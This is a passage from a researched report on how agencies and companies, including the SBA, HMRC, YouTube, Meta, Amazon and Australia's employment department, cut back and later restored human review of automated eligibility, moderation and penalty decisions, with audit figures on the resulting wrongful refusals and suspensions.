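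The review had up to four steps. One loan specialist examined the file and made a recommendation, and a second specialist checked it. If both agreed the loan was sound, they removed the code and closed the case. If either wanted to refuse all or part of the loan, the case went to a higher level for a final decision, and sometimes from there to senior officials.

The higher level of review was not working. The SBA told the inspector general that its review software could not handle the third and fourth steps, and that it did not know when it could add them. It also had no settled policy for recovering the money. Human reviewers could therefore approve a suspicious loan but lacked the authority to complete a refusal. The agency confirmed that it had closed 4,417 reviews of loans of $25,000 or less, all with full approval, and none that required the later steps.

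Of the 37,938 loans in the backlog, 26,234 were for $25,000 or less, and together these were worth $454 million. The inspector general reported that the SBA might not try to recover them even if it found them ineligible. The agency denied having such a cutoff and said the report wrongly implied that it would never finish the reviews. The inspector general replied that SBA officials had sent a memo with a $25,000 limit when asked for their policy on these loans. That memo covered small discrepancies in forgiveness amounts, not borrowers who should never have received a loan.

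Collecting a small debt may cost more than it brings in, but the SBA gave the inspector general no cost analysis. The agency agreed to complete the reviews by September 30, 2025, if it had enough resources.

Other suspicious loans did not get a hold code. In 2023 the SBA asked lenders which of their PPP loans they suspected of fraud, and they named 191,252, worth $8.8 billion. SBA OIG's *SBA's Use of Hold Codes for Potentially Fraudulent PPP Loans* (2025) found that the agency had left 45,761 of these without a hold code, including 17,269 that it had already forgiven in full. Officials had wanted to confirm with the lenders that their suspicions were current, but did not contact them. Without a hold code, these loans could miss the manual review it would have triggered.

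The government has since pursued suspected fraud much more aggressively. In September 2026, it barred about 870,000 people suspected of pandemic loan fraud from future federal loans, as CBS News' *Vance announces about 870,000 people suspected of defrauding COVID-era programs barred* (2026) reports. The Justice Department estimated the suspected fraud at $39 billion and said the borrowers would receive letters demanding repayment. Moorefield Examiner's *SBA Referral Leads IRS to Investigate Tax Liabilities* (2026) reports that the SBA has also referred more than $200 billion in suspected fraud to the IRS.

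This risks wrongly accusing borrowers. The SBA had flagged more than $400 billion in applications, loans and grants. After millions of human reviews, it expected to find about $36 billion in likely fraud. A flag alone is therefore weak evidence against a borrower. The $39 billion is close to that 2023 estimate, so the suspensions may rest largely on cases that people had reviewed. The $200 billion referral is much larger and closer to the inspector general's estimate of potential fraud, so it is more important for someone to examine each borrower's case before demanding money.

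### Software takes over eligibility for ordinary loans

The restored EIDL and PPP checks ended with the programs. PPP stopped taking applications in May 2021 and EIDL in May 2022. The SBA's main permanent loan program, 7(a), is better evidence of whether the agency had learned to keep people in the process. Private lenders make 7(a) loans, as they did PPP loans, and the SBA promises to cover part of the loss if the borrower defaults. From October 2019 to May 2023, lenders with delegated authority approved 92% of 7(a) loans themselves, according to SBA OIG (2024).

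Until August 2023, lenders decided whether an applicant was eligible and kept documents to prove it. If a loan defaulted, the SBA examined the file before paying the guarantee. The agency then took over the eligibility decision with an automated system, the Risk Mitigation Framework. Its policy cited "lessons learned from the Paycheck Protection Program" and the need for both speed and certainty. SBA OIG's *SBA's Screening of 7(a) Loan Applications Under its Risk Mitigation Framework* (2026) explains how the system worked:

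1. The applicant certified that it met all the requirements, and the lender submitted the application online.
2. Software compared the application with government and commercial databases.
3. If it found a possible problem, it returned an error code to the lender.
4. The lender uploaded documents, and an SBA employee decided whether they resolved the problem.
5. The SBA issued a loan number, and the lender could go ahead.

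By the end of 2024, the SBA had approved 73,302 loans worth about $32 billion in this way. Only 9,650 of them, or 13%, had an error code that an employee had to clear. The software made the SBA's eligibility decision for the other 87%.

The software fully checked only three of the policy's six requirements: whether the business was operating, whether it was in the United States, and whether it met the ownership rules for noncitizens who were permanent residents. It did not check whether the business was organized for profit or was small enough, and it screened for only 5 of the 19 types of business that cannot receive these loans. SBA managers said they did not have all the necessary data in electronic form. They relied on later audits and on the rule that a lender must not knowingly submit an ineligible application.

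SBA employees often reviewed loans superficially when a case did reach them. The inspector general's office examined 188 loans with cleared error codes and found that 71 of them, or 38%, lacked documents to support the decision. If the sample is representative, the same is true of about 3,600 of the 9,650 loans. In 62 of the 71 files, the warning was that the applicant might own other businesses, which could make it too large to qualify. Employees often relied on the lender's own memo without asking for the tax returns or sale contracts behind it. Without supporting documents, nobody can tell from the file whether the employee was right about the borrower's eligibility.

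Like the PPP, the 7(a) framework gave lenders less to lose from a bad application. In June 2023, the SBA had recommended redesigning lender protections in future emergency programs so that lenders would have "skin in the game". Yet under the 7(a) framework, if the agency verified an applicant and later found it ineligible, it could not refuse the lender's guarantee for that reason. The SBA had learned to screen borrowers before paying, but it gave less attention to who would check what the databases did not cover.

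### Lenders regain the decision

On June 1, 2025, while the inspector general was still investigating, the SBA returned the eligibility decision to lenders. The inspector general's office considered this a possible improvement and did not recommend repairs to the framework.

The change may have extended human review to more loans. A loan officer at a bank can ask for tax returns, check whether the business is organized for profit and refuse the application. If lenders have staff do these checks on every loan, people will review a far larger share than the 13% of approved loans that needed an SBA employee under the framework. Lenders also have more reason to be careful, because the SBA can again hold them responsible for an ineligible borrower when they ask it to pay a guarantee.

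The SBA made lenders responsible for the decision, but they can use software to make it. In the PPP's second round, seven lenders made more than 2.4 million loans in about five months, or over 18,000 a day, and the inspector general was concerned about their reliance on outside software and processing firms. Ordinary 7(a) loans are larger and far fewer, so lenders can examine them more closely, but the employees who do so work for companies that earn money by lending. The change could lead to more human review, but the SBA would need to show how many applications lenders' staff examine, and how often they get eligibility wrong, before it could count as a lasting reversal.

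SBA officials considered it impractical to review all 73,302 loans that went through the framework. They agreed to mark the loans by February 17, 2027, so that staff will check eligibility if the lender asks for payment under the guarantee. They intend to seek the money back if the lender knew the borrower was ineligible. If an ineligible borrower keeps up the payments, the loan will not get this review.

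## Faster reversals at technology companies and the British tax authority

Some organizations have reacted much faster than Michigan, which took nearly two years to stop its software from deciding fraud cases alone, or Australia, which took more than four to stop raising debts from averaged pay. Facebook promised more human review six days after a scandal broke, and YouTube began bringing reviewers back after about six months. Britain's tax authority restored a missing check less than three months after it began stopping families' payments. Newspapers reported a similar change at Amazon in 2026, but the company denies it.

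### Facebook's advertising categories

In September 2017, the news organization ProPublica found that advertisers could aim Facebook posts at people who were interested in "how to burn Jews" or listed "NaziParty" as their employer (Pullen, 2017, *Facebook Ads Could Be Programmed to Reach ‘Jew Haters’ and ‘NaziParty’ Workers*). Software had built these categories from what users had entered about themselves. The "Jew hater" topics reached only 2,274 people (Seetharaman, 2017, *Facebook Looks to Curtail Ads Targeting Users Interested in Anti-Semitic Topics*).

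Facebook deleted the categories when ProPublica asked about them, then removed all four targeting fields that the software had filled. On September 20, chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg promised tighter enforcement and more human review of automated processes, according to Fortune (2017). By then, staff had checked the existing options by hand, and the company restored about 5,000 terms, according to MarTech's *Facebook will add ‘more human review’ of ad-targeting options*.

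Facebook therefore added a human check to an automated process that may never have had one before. It did review the existing terms, but its promise of continuing review is harder to assess because Sandberg did not give the number of extra reviewers and a spokeswoman declined to comment. Without that number, nobody outside the company can tell whether the review later shrank.

In May 2025, the American broadcaster NPR obtained internal documents about a different kind of review at Meta, Facebook's parent company. Before Meta launched a new feature, reviewers assessed whether it might violate privacy, harm minors or spread misleading content. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported that people had until recently done almost all of this work. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta now planned to automate up to 90% of the assessments.

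The plan also reduced the reviewers' authority. Previously, risk assessors had to approve an update before it could go out to billions of users. According to NPR's report, carried by The Public's Radio, manual review would no longer be the default, and product teams would decide whether to ask for it. The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection* reports Meta's reply that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle complex cases, and that products in the European Union would go through a separate process.

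In 2017, staff checked the terms that Facebook offered to advertisers, whereas the 2025 plan covered risk assessments of new features. Meta could automate most of those assessments and still have people check advertising terms, so the plan is not evidence that the 2017 promise lapsed. The 90% figure is also an upper limit from a planning document, and Meta may have automated less.

### YouTube during the pandemic

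YouTube's software normally flags videos that may break the rules for people to assess. In March 2020 YouTube reduced office staffing because of the pandemic and announced that its systems would temporarily remove some videos without human review. The reviewing team had about 10,000 people, some of whom could not work, according to a Financial Times article quoted in *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020).

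YouTube explained its reasoning in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). It could limit removals to what the remaining reviewers had time to check, which would leave more harmful videos online, or let the software remove more videos, including some that broke no rules. It chose the second option and accepted lower accuracy for videos that the software flagged as linked to violent extremism or possibly harmful to children.

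The table combines YouTube's figures with those in Tubefilter (2020) and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appeals per 100 removals | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | About 40,000 | 161,000 |

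Owners appealed about the same share of removals as before but won twice as often, so the software was making more mistakes, at least among the videos whose owners appealed. The 161,000 reinstated videos are the minimum number of wrongful removals, since owners did not challenge 97% of removals. According to YouTube, reviewers clear millions of videos flagged by the software in a normal quarter. If the software removed even a fraction of these while the reviewers were away, the number of wrongful removals could have been far higher.

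The extra 5.3 million removals also included videos that broke the rules. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000, and the figures do not show how many were mistakes. YouTube limited the harm from mistakes by usually not issuing a strike when no person had reviewed the video. Three strikes within 90 days close a channel. YouTube also put extra resources into appeals, so human review partly moved from before the removal to after it, for people who appealed.

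In September 2020, YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that the company was bringing back more human reviewers and acknowledged that the machines were less precise than people, Tubefilter reported. YouTube had reduced human review because of a health emergency and had called the change temporary from the start. Bringing reviewers back is therefore weaker evidence that the company had learned from the errors than if it had cut them to save money and then rehired them.

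YouTube removals had fallen to 4.4 million by the second quarter of 2022, below the level before the pandemic, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines implementation update for Q2 2022*. The drop is consistent with people again clearing innocent videos, but changes in uploads or rules could also explain it. Software had first flagged 93% of the removed videos. The share was 95% two years earlier, when many reviewers were absent, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). The shares are close because they measure whether software or a person first flagged a video. They do not show who decided to remove it, so they cannot establish whether human review lasted.

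### Child benefit and the missing employment check

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the United Kingdom. But after the first claim, HMRC may not have contact with a claimant again until the child is 16, so it can keep paying people who have moved abroad. To find them, it arranged to use passenger records held by the Home Office, the interior ministry. The National Audit Office, Parliament's auditor, examined what followed in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

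HMRC ran a pilot from March to December 2024:

1. It sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants.
2. The Home Office compared them with airline records and returned those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.
3. Experienced HMRC staff looked for signs that these people still had jobs in the UK. They used Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages and deduct tax.
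4. HMRC suspended payments to everyone who remained and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK.

HMRC planned to use experienced staff when it expanded the scheme in 2025, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary workers. It considered the employment check too complicated for them. At a workshop that May, operational and policy staff decided to move the check to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. No senior official was responsible for the whole scheme, and nobody formally assessed the risk.

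Two other changes made the expansion harsher. People who had traveled to most European countries now received a 14-page form with 73 questions, which HMRC had not tested. The Home Office also searched five years of travel instead of one, which HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the expansion had begun.

The travel records had flaws that the employment check had partly made up for. They included people who had booked a flight and then canceled. They left out ferries and trains, so someone who flew out and came home by sea could seem never to have returned. The same could happen to Northern Ireland residents who flew out and came home through Ireland, across the land border. Because the search covered five years, HMRC even questioned some claims for children born after the supposed absence.

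Between August and October 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payments in every one. One claimant, who worked at the supermarket chain Tesco, pointed out that his payroll tax (PAYE) records would have shown he was living in the UK, according to The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*.

HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff carried out each suspension by following guidance. If so, the expansion made human review less thorough but did not abolish it. But the staff acted on a travel match without checking employment records that HMRC already held, so their involvement might not count as meaningful under the ICO's draft guidance.

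### How many families HMRC wrongly cut off

Calls from claimants rose in early October, and by the middle of the month HMRC realized it had a problem. It brought back a simplified employment check on October 29, according to a summary of its letter to Parliament in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025). It trained the new staff to do the check, which suggests it could have given them a simpler version from the start. It also stopped opening enquiries, apologized, and let people confirm their eligibility by telephone, without sending documents.

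The table uses the National Audit Office's figures, which run to April 2026.

| | Pilot | First expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the employment check | 527, before suspension | 5,327, after suspension |
| Confirmed eligible in another way | 1,411 | 8,829 |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 | 9,010 |
| Still open | 0 | 628 |
| Suspended, then cleared or found eligible | 1,411 (39% of suspensions) | 14,156 (59% of suspensions) |

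The missing check accounts for 5,327 of the 14,156 wrongful suspensions, or 38%. If HMRC had run that check first, it would still have suspended payments to about 18,500 people, nearly half of them eligible. Even in the pilot, 39% of the people whose payments stopped were entitled to them. HMRC considered the pilot a success because the other 61% were ineligible, compared with 50% in its other child benefit enquiries. It took this as support for suspending payments immediately. That rate may be good enough for writing to people, but it is a weak reason to stop their payments before they can answer.

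More recent figures are slightly worse. By July 27, 2026, HMRC had closed about 23,700 cases and found about 14,400 claimants, or 61%, eligible, according to a letter to Parliament from its chief executive, Marks (2026). The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* reported that HMRC had expected about 64% to be *ineligible*.

Both groups may contain errors. The National Audit Office thought that telephone confirmation had probably made it easier to pass as eligible. HMRC also ends the benefit of people who do not reply, so some of those it counts as ineligible may have been entitled to it. Its count of ineligible people rose from about 1,000 in December to 9,600 in February, then fell to 9,300 by July as some won a reconsideration.

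HMRC backdated the payments it restored. By April 2026 it had also paid £3,200 in compensation, shared among 51 people.

### The restarted child benefit scheme

When HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, it put the employment check back at the beginning. It added ferry and Channel Tunnel records, excluded people in Northern Ireland who had traveled to Ireland, and shortened the forms. It gave claimants a month to reply before suspending anything. At first it opened only 50 cases a week, and a separate team checked how each one was handled.

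By late July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. Almost half of the closed enquiries involved ineligible claimants. So HMRC still questions many eligible people under the new process, but those who answer within a month keep their payments. The delay before suspension protects people whom the employment check can't clear, such as the self-employed, who do not appear in PAYE.

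HMRC now has to maintain the restored checks across a larger caseload. By late July it had opened well over the roughly 2,100 cases it would have reached at its initial pace of 100 a week. Marks wrote that HMRC had kept the changes from the trial phase and now treated the scheme as normal business, but he did not say how many cases a separate team still checked.

HMRC is also under pressure to find more ineligible claimants, because Marks now expects the scheme to save less than the roughly £350 million over five years that the government had expected. To limit the shortfall, HMRC is considering searching a longer period of travel records, one of the changes that went wrong in 2025. This time it proposes to exclude absences that ended before the person began receiving child benefit and to avoid investigating anyone twice for the same absence. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee is still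 examining the scheme in *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026), an inquiry into how government should manage the risks of new anti-fraud methods.

### The disputed sign-off rule at Amazon

Amazon's case concerns changes to software, not decisions about people. In early March 2026, four serious incidents hit its shopping site in one week, and one kept customers from checking out for six hours, according to Fortune (2026). A briefing note for a meeting of engineers, obtained by the Financial Times, described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026).

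According to *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026), Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president at Amazon, reportedly wrote in an email that more senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. If Amazon had adopted this rule, the author's rank and the use of AI would have determined which software changes needed a second person's approval.

Amazon denied that it had introduced any new approval requirement for engineers working with AI tools. It said only one of the incidents involved such a tool, which had given an engineer inaccurate advice from an outdated internal wiki, and none involved code written by AI. It also said that the Financial Times had corrected some of its first claims. Fortune reported that the newspaper had seen two versions of the briefing note and that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. The deletion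 may have been meant to correct a mistake or to avoid embarrassment.

The sign-off rule therefore can't count as an established reversal. In its account of an earlier interruption at its cloud business, Amazon confirmed that it afterwards introduced a different check, mandatory peer review for access to live systems. It has not published how often reviewers refuse access, so it is not known how thorough the reviews are.

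### What companies and public bodies disclose

Outsiders know far more about HMRC's decision to drop its employment check than about any of the companies' decisions, largely because of the auditors. In November 2025, the government told Parliament that HMRC had left out the check "to streamline the process" (UK Parliament, 2025). The National Audit Office obtained internal documents and found that the main reason was a shortage of experienced staff. It could also trace the decision to a particular workshop and compare results before and after.

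The public evidence about Amazon consists of leaked documents and the company's denial. The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* reported that the company had supplied no data for an independent analysis of what caused the incidents.

YouTube publishes more data, and its appeal figures provided evidence that automatic removal had become less accurate. But the figures provide little evidence of how thoroughly reviewers examine videos, because none directly measures the time they spend on each one.

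Outsiders also depend on the company to find its own mistakes. In June 2020 Google revised YouTube's appeal totals because they had included appeals against actions other than video removals, and corrected its late-2019 figures for reinstated videos, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. YouTube also slightly overstated the rise in removals that spring, saying they had more than doubled when the published totals show an increase of 87%.

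HMRC corrected its early child benefit results after finding errors in how it had recorded them, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). The National Audit Office relied on HMRC's unaudited data and did not examine individual claims, whereas the inspector general for the American loan programs examined borrowers' files. HMRC also could not tell the auditors how long it took on average to restore payments, or how many people had received the 14-page form. The National Audit Office recommended that HMRC start monitoring claimants' experience.

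Even when a regulator requires a company to carry out reviews, the public may not be able to see how good they are. *Meta plans to automate many of its product risk assessments* (Ha, 2025) reports that a 2012 agreement with the U.S. Federal Trade Commission requires Meta to review its products for privacy risks. The public learned of the plan to automate most of those reviews only because NPR obtained internal documents.

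## Australian job seekers: a human decision the law allowed and the system skipped

Two Australian agencies never started making a judgment that Parliament had added to the law, whereas HMRC dropped a check that its experienced staff already knew how to do. From April 2022, Australian officials could let a job seeker keep their benefit even if the person had repeatedly broken the rules without a good excuse. The agencies' computer system kept cancelling these benefits automatically until July 2024, when the department in charge paused the cancellations. It later paused several other penalties. The department restarted two penalties on October 26, 2026 and expects to restart the rest in early 2027.

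### How a missed appointment can stop a benefit

Australians on unemployment benefits must carry out tasks known as mutual obligations, such as applying for a set number of jobs and attending appointments. Since July 2018, the Targeted Compliance Framework has set the penalties for failing to do so. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the framework. Services Australia, the agency behind Robodebt, pays the benefits and imposes the heaviest penalties. More than two thirds of job seekers also have a provider, an outside organization that DEWR pays to help them find work and to enforce their obligations.

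Job seekers start in the Green Zone, enter the Warning Zone with their first demerit point, and can end up in the Penalty Zone. The table shows who decides at each stage. It draws on the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) and its sequel, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

| Event | Who decides | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Missed task in the Green or Warning Zone | The provider decides whether there was a valid reason | A demerit, and a suspended payment if the person does not respond within five business days |
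| Third demerit | The provider interviews the job seeker | Return to the Green Zone if the obligations are too demanding |
| Fifth demerit | Services Australia assesses whether the person can meet the obligations | Return to the Green Zone with no demerits, or entry into the Penalty Zone |
| Missed task in the Penalty Zone | The system suspends the payment at once, then Services Australia investigates | Loss of one week's payment, then two weeks', then cancellation |

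Job seekers cannot formally appeal a demerit or a finding that they are capable of meeting their obligations. If Services Australia cancels someone's payment, they lose four weeks of income and have to apply again. In 2025 the ordinary benefit was at most A$836.50 a fortnight, and the estimated poverty line for a single adult was A$978.

### "Must" becomes "may"

Section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act covers people who persistently fail to meet their obligations and have no reasonable excuse. Until April 2022, it said the secretary of the department "must" reduce or cancel their payment. An amendment then changed "must" to "may". Services Australia's officers exercised this power on the secretary's behalf.

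Officers therefore had to consider whether a penalty was the right response, even after deciding that a job seeker had no reasonable excuse. In a hypothetical case, a man in the Penalty Zone sleeps through an appointment and has no excuse, but he will be evicted if he misses his rent. An officer would have had to penalize him under the old wording but could spare him under the new one. The government gave a milder example of someone who misses a morning appointment and turns up later the same day.

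The amendment gave officers more authority and called for a deeper review that considered the person's circumstances as well as the excuse. It did not extend review to more cases, because an officer already examined every case of this kind.

The government introduced the bill for the change in May 2021, and the act took effect on April 8, 2022, four months before the government set up the Robodebt royal commission. Wong and Mitchell's *Shadows of robodebt as welfare unlawfully cancelled* mistakenly described the change as one of the laws that followed the commission.

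DEWR did not intend the amendments to widen human review. It told the ombudsman, Iain Anderson, that they were meant to reflect existing practice more accurately. Officers sometimes restored a payment soon after cancelling it because they had accepted a late excuse, and the word "may" gave this a firmer legal basis. But Parliament enacted a much broader discretion, which the section did not confine to late excuses.

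### How the system skipped the second question

The agencies changed neither the software nor the officers' procedures. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, a case in the Penalty Zone continued to run as follows:

1. A provider reported that the job seeker had failed to meet an obligation.
2. A Services Australia officer spoke to the job seeker and decided whether there was a reasonable excuse.
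3. If the officer accepted the excuse, they recorded this and the payment continued.
4. If not, they recorded the failure. On the third such failure, the system immediately cancelled the payment.

Officers could not record a failure without cancelling the payment, because the same entry did both. They also did not consider on their own initiative whether to cancel, because under their procedures the excuse was still the only thing to consider. Fixing this would have required both a separate option in the software and new instructions on when to use it.

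Between April 8, 2022 and July 4, 2024, the agencies made 985 of these cancellations, affecting 964 people. Anderson concluded that the cancellations were unlawful. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with an average of 16% of people using provider services. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness.

Officers did take the first question seriously. Over the same period they investigated 18,170 reported failures and rejected 27% of them after talking to the job seeker, most often because the person had been ill or had confused the date, time or place. The human review that the software allowed therefore protected thousands of people.

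The figure of 964 leaves out people who lost part of their income. Of the about 13,300 reported failures that stood, only 985 led to cancellation. Most of the others presumably cost the job seeker one or two weeks' payment, and the word "may" applied to those penalties too. DEWR paused those penalties in March 2025, eight months after it paused the cancellations.

After the pause of July 2024, the system automatically cut off benefits for another 45 people under a different rule. That rule covers people who do not re-engage with employment services within four weeks of being told to. DEWR paused it in September 2024.

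### Why nobody changed the software

DEWR's policy staff knew the system cancelled payments automatically and assumed the department's lawyers knew too. The lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. They told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that the amendments "were therefore never designed to support automation". Neither group checked with the other, so the department drafted a discretionary power without working out how anyone would use it.

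Services Australia came close to finding the problem. In April 2021 it asked DEWR for more detail about the removal of the word "must" and said a meeting was "critically important". After the meeting, DEWR wrote that the bill would support existing processes rather than change them, and that it understood that Services Australia had identified no effects on its own work. Services Australia raised no further concerns and kept no record of how it had concluded there would be no effects. The government introduced the bill a month later.

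The agencies' quality checks could not catch the mistake. DEWR tested whether new software followed its business rules, but those rules were out of date. Services Australia checked samples of decisions for legal errors, but both agencies believed that automatic cancellation was lawful, so a checker would have passed a decision made that way. To find the error, someone had to compare what the software did with the text of the act.

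DEWR had other reasons to distrust the system. In April 2020 its IT staff had found an error that kept people in the Penalty Zone for too long. The department did not fix this error or a similar one until August and September 2023, and together they affected 1,165 people. The repairs caused a third error, which led to 99 wrong penalties. A fourth error, present since 2018, had put people into the Penalty Zone before Services Australia had finished assessing them.

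Outside lawyers noticed the unlawful cancellations in September 2023, while advising DEWR on something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on July 4. Anderson accepted that it may not have been clear in September whether to stop, but thought the draft advice gave DEWR enough reason to act at once. While the department waited a few more months, job seekers bore the risk that it was wrong.

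DEWR also made no full public statement about the pause until February 2025, although it had told the ombudsman's office in late November 2024. That February, Services Australia was still writing to tell people in the Penalty Zone that their next failure could lead to cancellation.

### The Digital Protections Framework

The 2022 act contained a safeguard that might have exposed the error. It required DEWR's secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a set of rules for the use of technology in employment services. The rules had to cover natural justice, human rights, transparency, freedom from bias, privacy and accessibility. The government added this requirement in response to concerns about automation, but the act set no deadline for issuing the framework.

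DEWR worked through 2022 and 2023 on draft rules to protect job seekers from harm by automated decisions. After the Robodebt royal commission reported on such harm in July 2023, the secretary delayed the rules so that they would fit the government's planned approach to automated decisions in general. The Commonwealth Ombudsman thought the department should have issued the rules and revised them later if necessary.

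DEWR did not consult the public on a draft of the framework until September 2026, and more than four years after the act took effect, it was still considering the responses. Even if the framework had been ready on time, it might not have prevented the cancellations. It would have required reasonable steps to check the quality of automated processes, but DEWR said the draft mostly put existing protections into law, and those protections had not caught the problem.

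### Pauses and reviews

DEWR paused penalties one at a time as it found more legal and technical problems. The Australian Council of Social Service, an umbrella body for welfare organizations, said these problems had affected more than 10,000 people by March 2025. It was then calling for the whole framework to be abolished (ACOSS, 2025).

| Penalty | Paused | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation for repeated failures in the Penalty Zone | July 4, 2024 | Expected back in early 2027 |
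| Cancellation for not re-engaging within four weeks | September 24, 2024 | Restarted October 26, 2026 |
| Cancellation for losing a job through one's own behavior | March 5, 2025 | Expected back in early 2027 |
| Loss of one or two weeks' payment for repeated failures | March 6, 2025 | Expected back in early 2027 |

The department also commissioned a legal review and asked the consulting firm Deloitte to check the computer system against the department's policies and business rules. Deloitte finished in June 2025 and found that the system had become increasingly unstable and did not match the intent of the policy or the law. Deloitte could not vouch for the system's decisions. According to ACOSS, it also found that the system applied penalties and suspensions automatically "without sufficient safeguards". The problems therefore went well beyond one overlooked word, and DEWR could not make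 the framework lawful by adding a single step.

### What officers would need to decide well

In December 2025, Anderson published his second report, on whether the decisions leading up to the cancellations had been fair. His findings suggest that a new human decision would be superficial unless the officer also had better information.

Officers relied on providers' notes, which the Commonwealth Ombudsman found minimal and generic. Job seekers therefore had to explain their circumstances to a stranger, often by telephone, without knowing what the provider had written. From July to September 2024, Services Australia found that 51% of the 3,820 people it assessed could not meet the obligations providers had set. In 60% of those cases, the main reason was something the person had only just disclosed. Human review worked well for people who spoke up, but officers might have found that some of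 the others should not be in the Penalty Zone either if their files had recorded their problems.

Providers' decisions were often wrong in other ways. DEWR removed 17% to 19% of the failures it examined in three groups of cases from July 2022 to July 2024. In the same two years, it issued 11 warning notices to providers and put one provider on a performance improvement plan. It told the ombudsman it had an app to detect suspicious patterns, such as a provider suddenly issuing many more demerits, but later said the app was unfinished.

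The ombudsman also objected to the automatic suspensions in the Penalty Zone. A suspended job seeker gets the money back after re-engaging or giving a valid reason, but in the meantime may be unable to pay rent. Services Australia rejected 27% of the failures it investigated there, so the system had stopped the payments of many people who had a reasonable excuse. Anderson recommended giving job seekers in the Penalty Zone five days to respond before their payments are suspended, as people in the other zones already have. In its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025), DEWR accepted the recommendations that concerned it.

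Suspensions are far more common than the penalties that led to the scandal. In 2023–24, providers issued 1,373,295 suspensions to 734,220 people, of whom 6,895 faced a financial penalty. The second question that Parliament added in 2022 therefore arises for fewer than one in a hundred of the people whose payments are suspended. Suspensions continued while the cancellations were on hold, and ACOSS (2025) counted a million in the year to December 2025.

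### Compensation for unlawful cancellations

DEWR did not automatically compensate everyone whose payment it had unlawfully cancelled. It first asked whether an officer who had considered the person's circumstances would have cancelled the payment anyway. In effect, it made the missing decision up to three years late, mostly from computer records.

The records alone supported compensation for 603 of the 964 people. The department invited the other 361 to send more information, and only 54 did. It then recommended compensation for 37 of those 54, and for another 11 people after rechecking its own records. By December 1, 2025, it had paid 604 people a total of $872,964, an average of about $1,445 each, or roughly four weeks of benefit.

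More than two thirds of the people who sent information received a favorable decision, so some of the 307 who did not reply might have qualified too. Those with the best evidence were probably more likely to reply, but DEWR had also made replying difficult. In its first letter, DEWR did not say when or why the cancellation had happened. Anyone with further losses, such as the cost of a loan, had to make a separate claim. The Commonwealth Ombudsman considered it unfair to make people search for old evidence because of an error by the agencies.

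The government set aside new money for compensation in December 2025. In October 2026, DEWR began inviting people who, based on its data, were most likely to have lost out, and others can apply without an invitation. According to DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the department would consider whether, when the payment stopped, a person had found a job, earned too much to qualify or moved to another benefit. The new process also covers non-financial losses, but people still have to submit a claim.

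### The redesigned decision

In the same December 2025 update, DEWR promised that before reducing or cancelling payments to job seekers who had not met their mutual obligations, officers would thoroughly consider each person's circumstances, including the risk of homelessness, family violence and other barriers. The government provided $44 million for this and for repairs to the system, most of it to pay for human decision-makers, according to The Point (2026).

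The new plan is the first part of this episode that could become a reversal, because it follows harm and provides staff. The 2022 amendment changed what officers were allowed to do. The plan would also give them time to decide, instructions on what to consider, and software that takes no action until they have decided.

Building the safeguards has taken longer than drafting the amendment. DEWR's secretary, Simon Duggan, told a Senate committee in 2026 that the work was complex and needed an extended period, Shepparton News reported. On August 4, 2026, Duggan said in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that penalties for repeated failures would stay paused until the safeguards were ready, which he expected in the first quarter of 2027. Cancellations for refusing work or losing a job through one's own behavior would also stay paused until then.

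Duggan also reported changes that address the mistakes of 2021. DEWR and Services Australia now have a protocol that sets out who does what when they prepare new legislation. Under it, somebody should have to answer a question like Services Australia's about the word "must" before a bill reaches Parliament. The two agencies are also testing and mapping the processes that can affect a payment, and DEWR gives its staff annual training that covers how to exercise discretion.

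### The restart of October 2026

DEWR restored two penalties before the others. The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) confirmed that the department had resumed cancelling the payments of people who do not re-engage within four weeks, and suspending payments when someone refuses a suitable job or fails to start one. Duggan had made the restart conditional on successful tests, software changes and better guidance for decision-makers. In October, according to Brookes's *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (2026), the department said it was putting the "necessary IT changes" and "improved guidance and training" in place.

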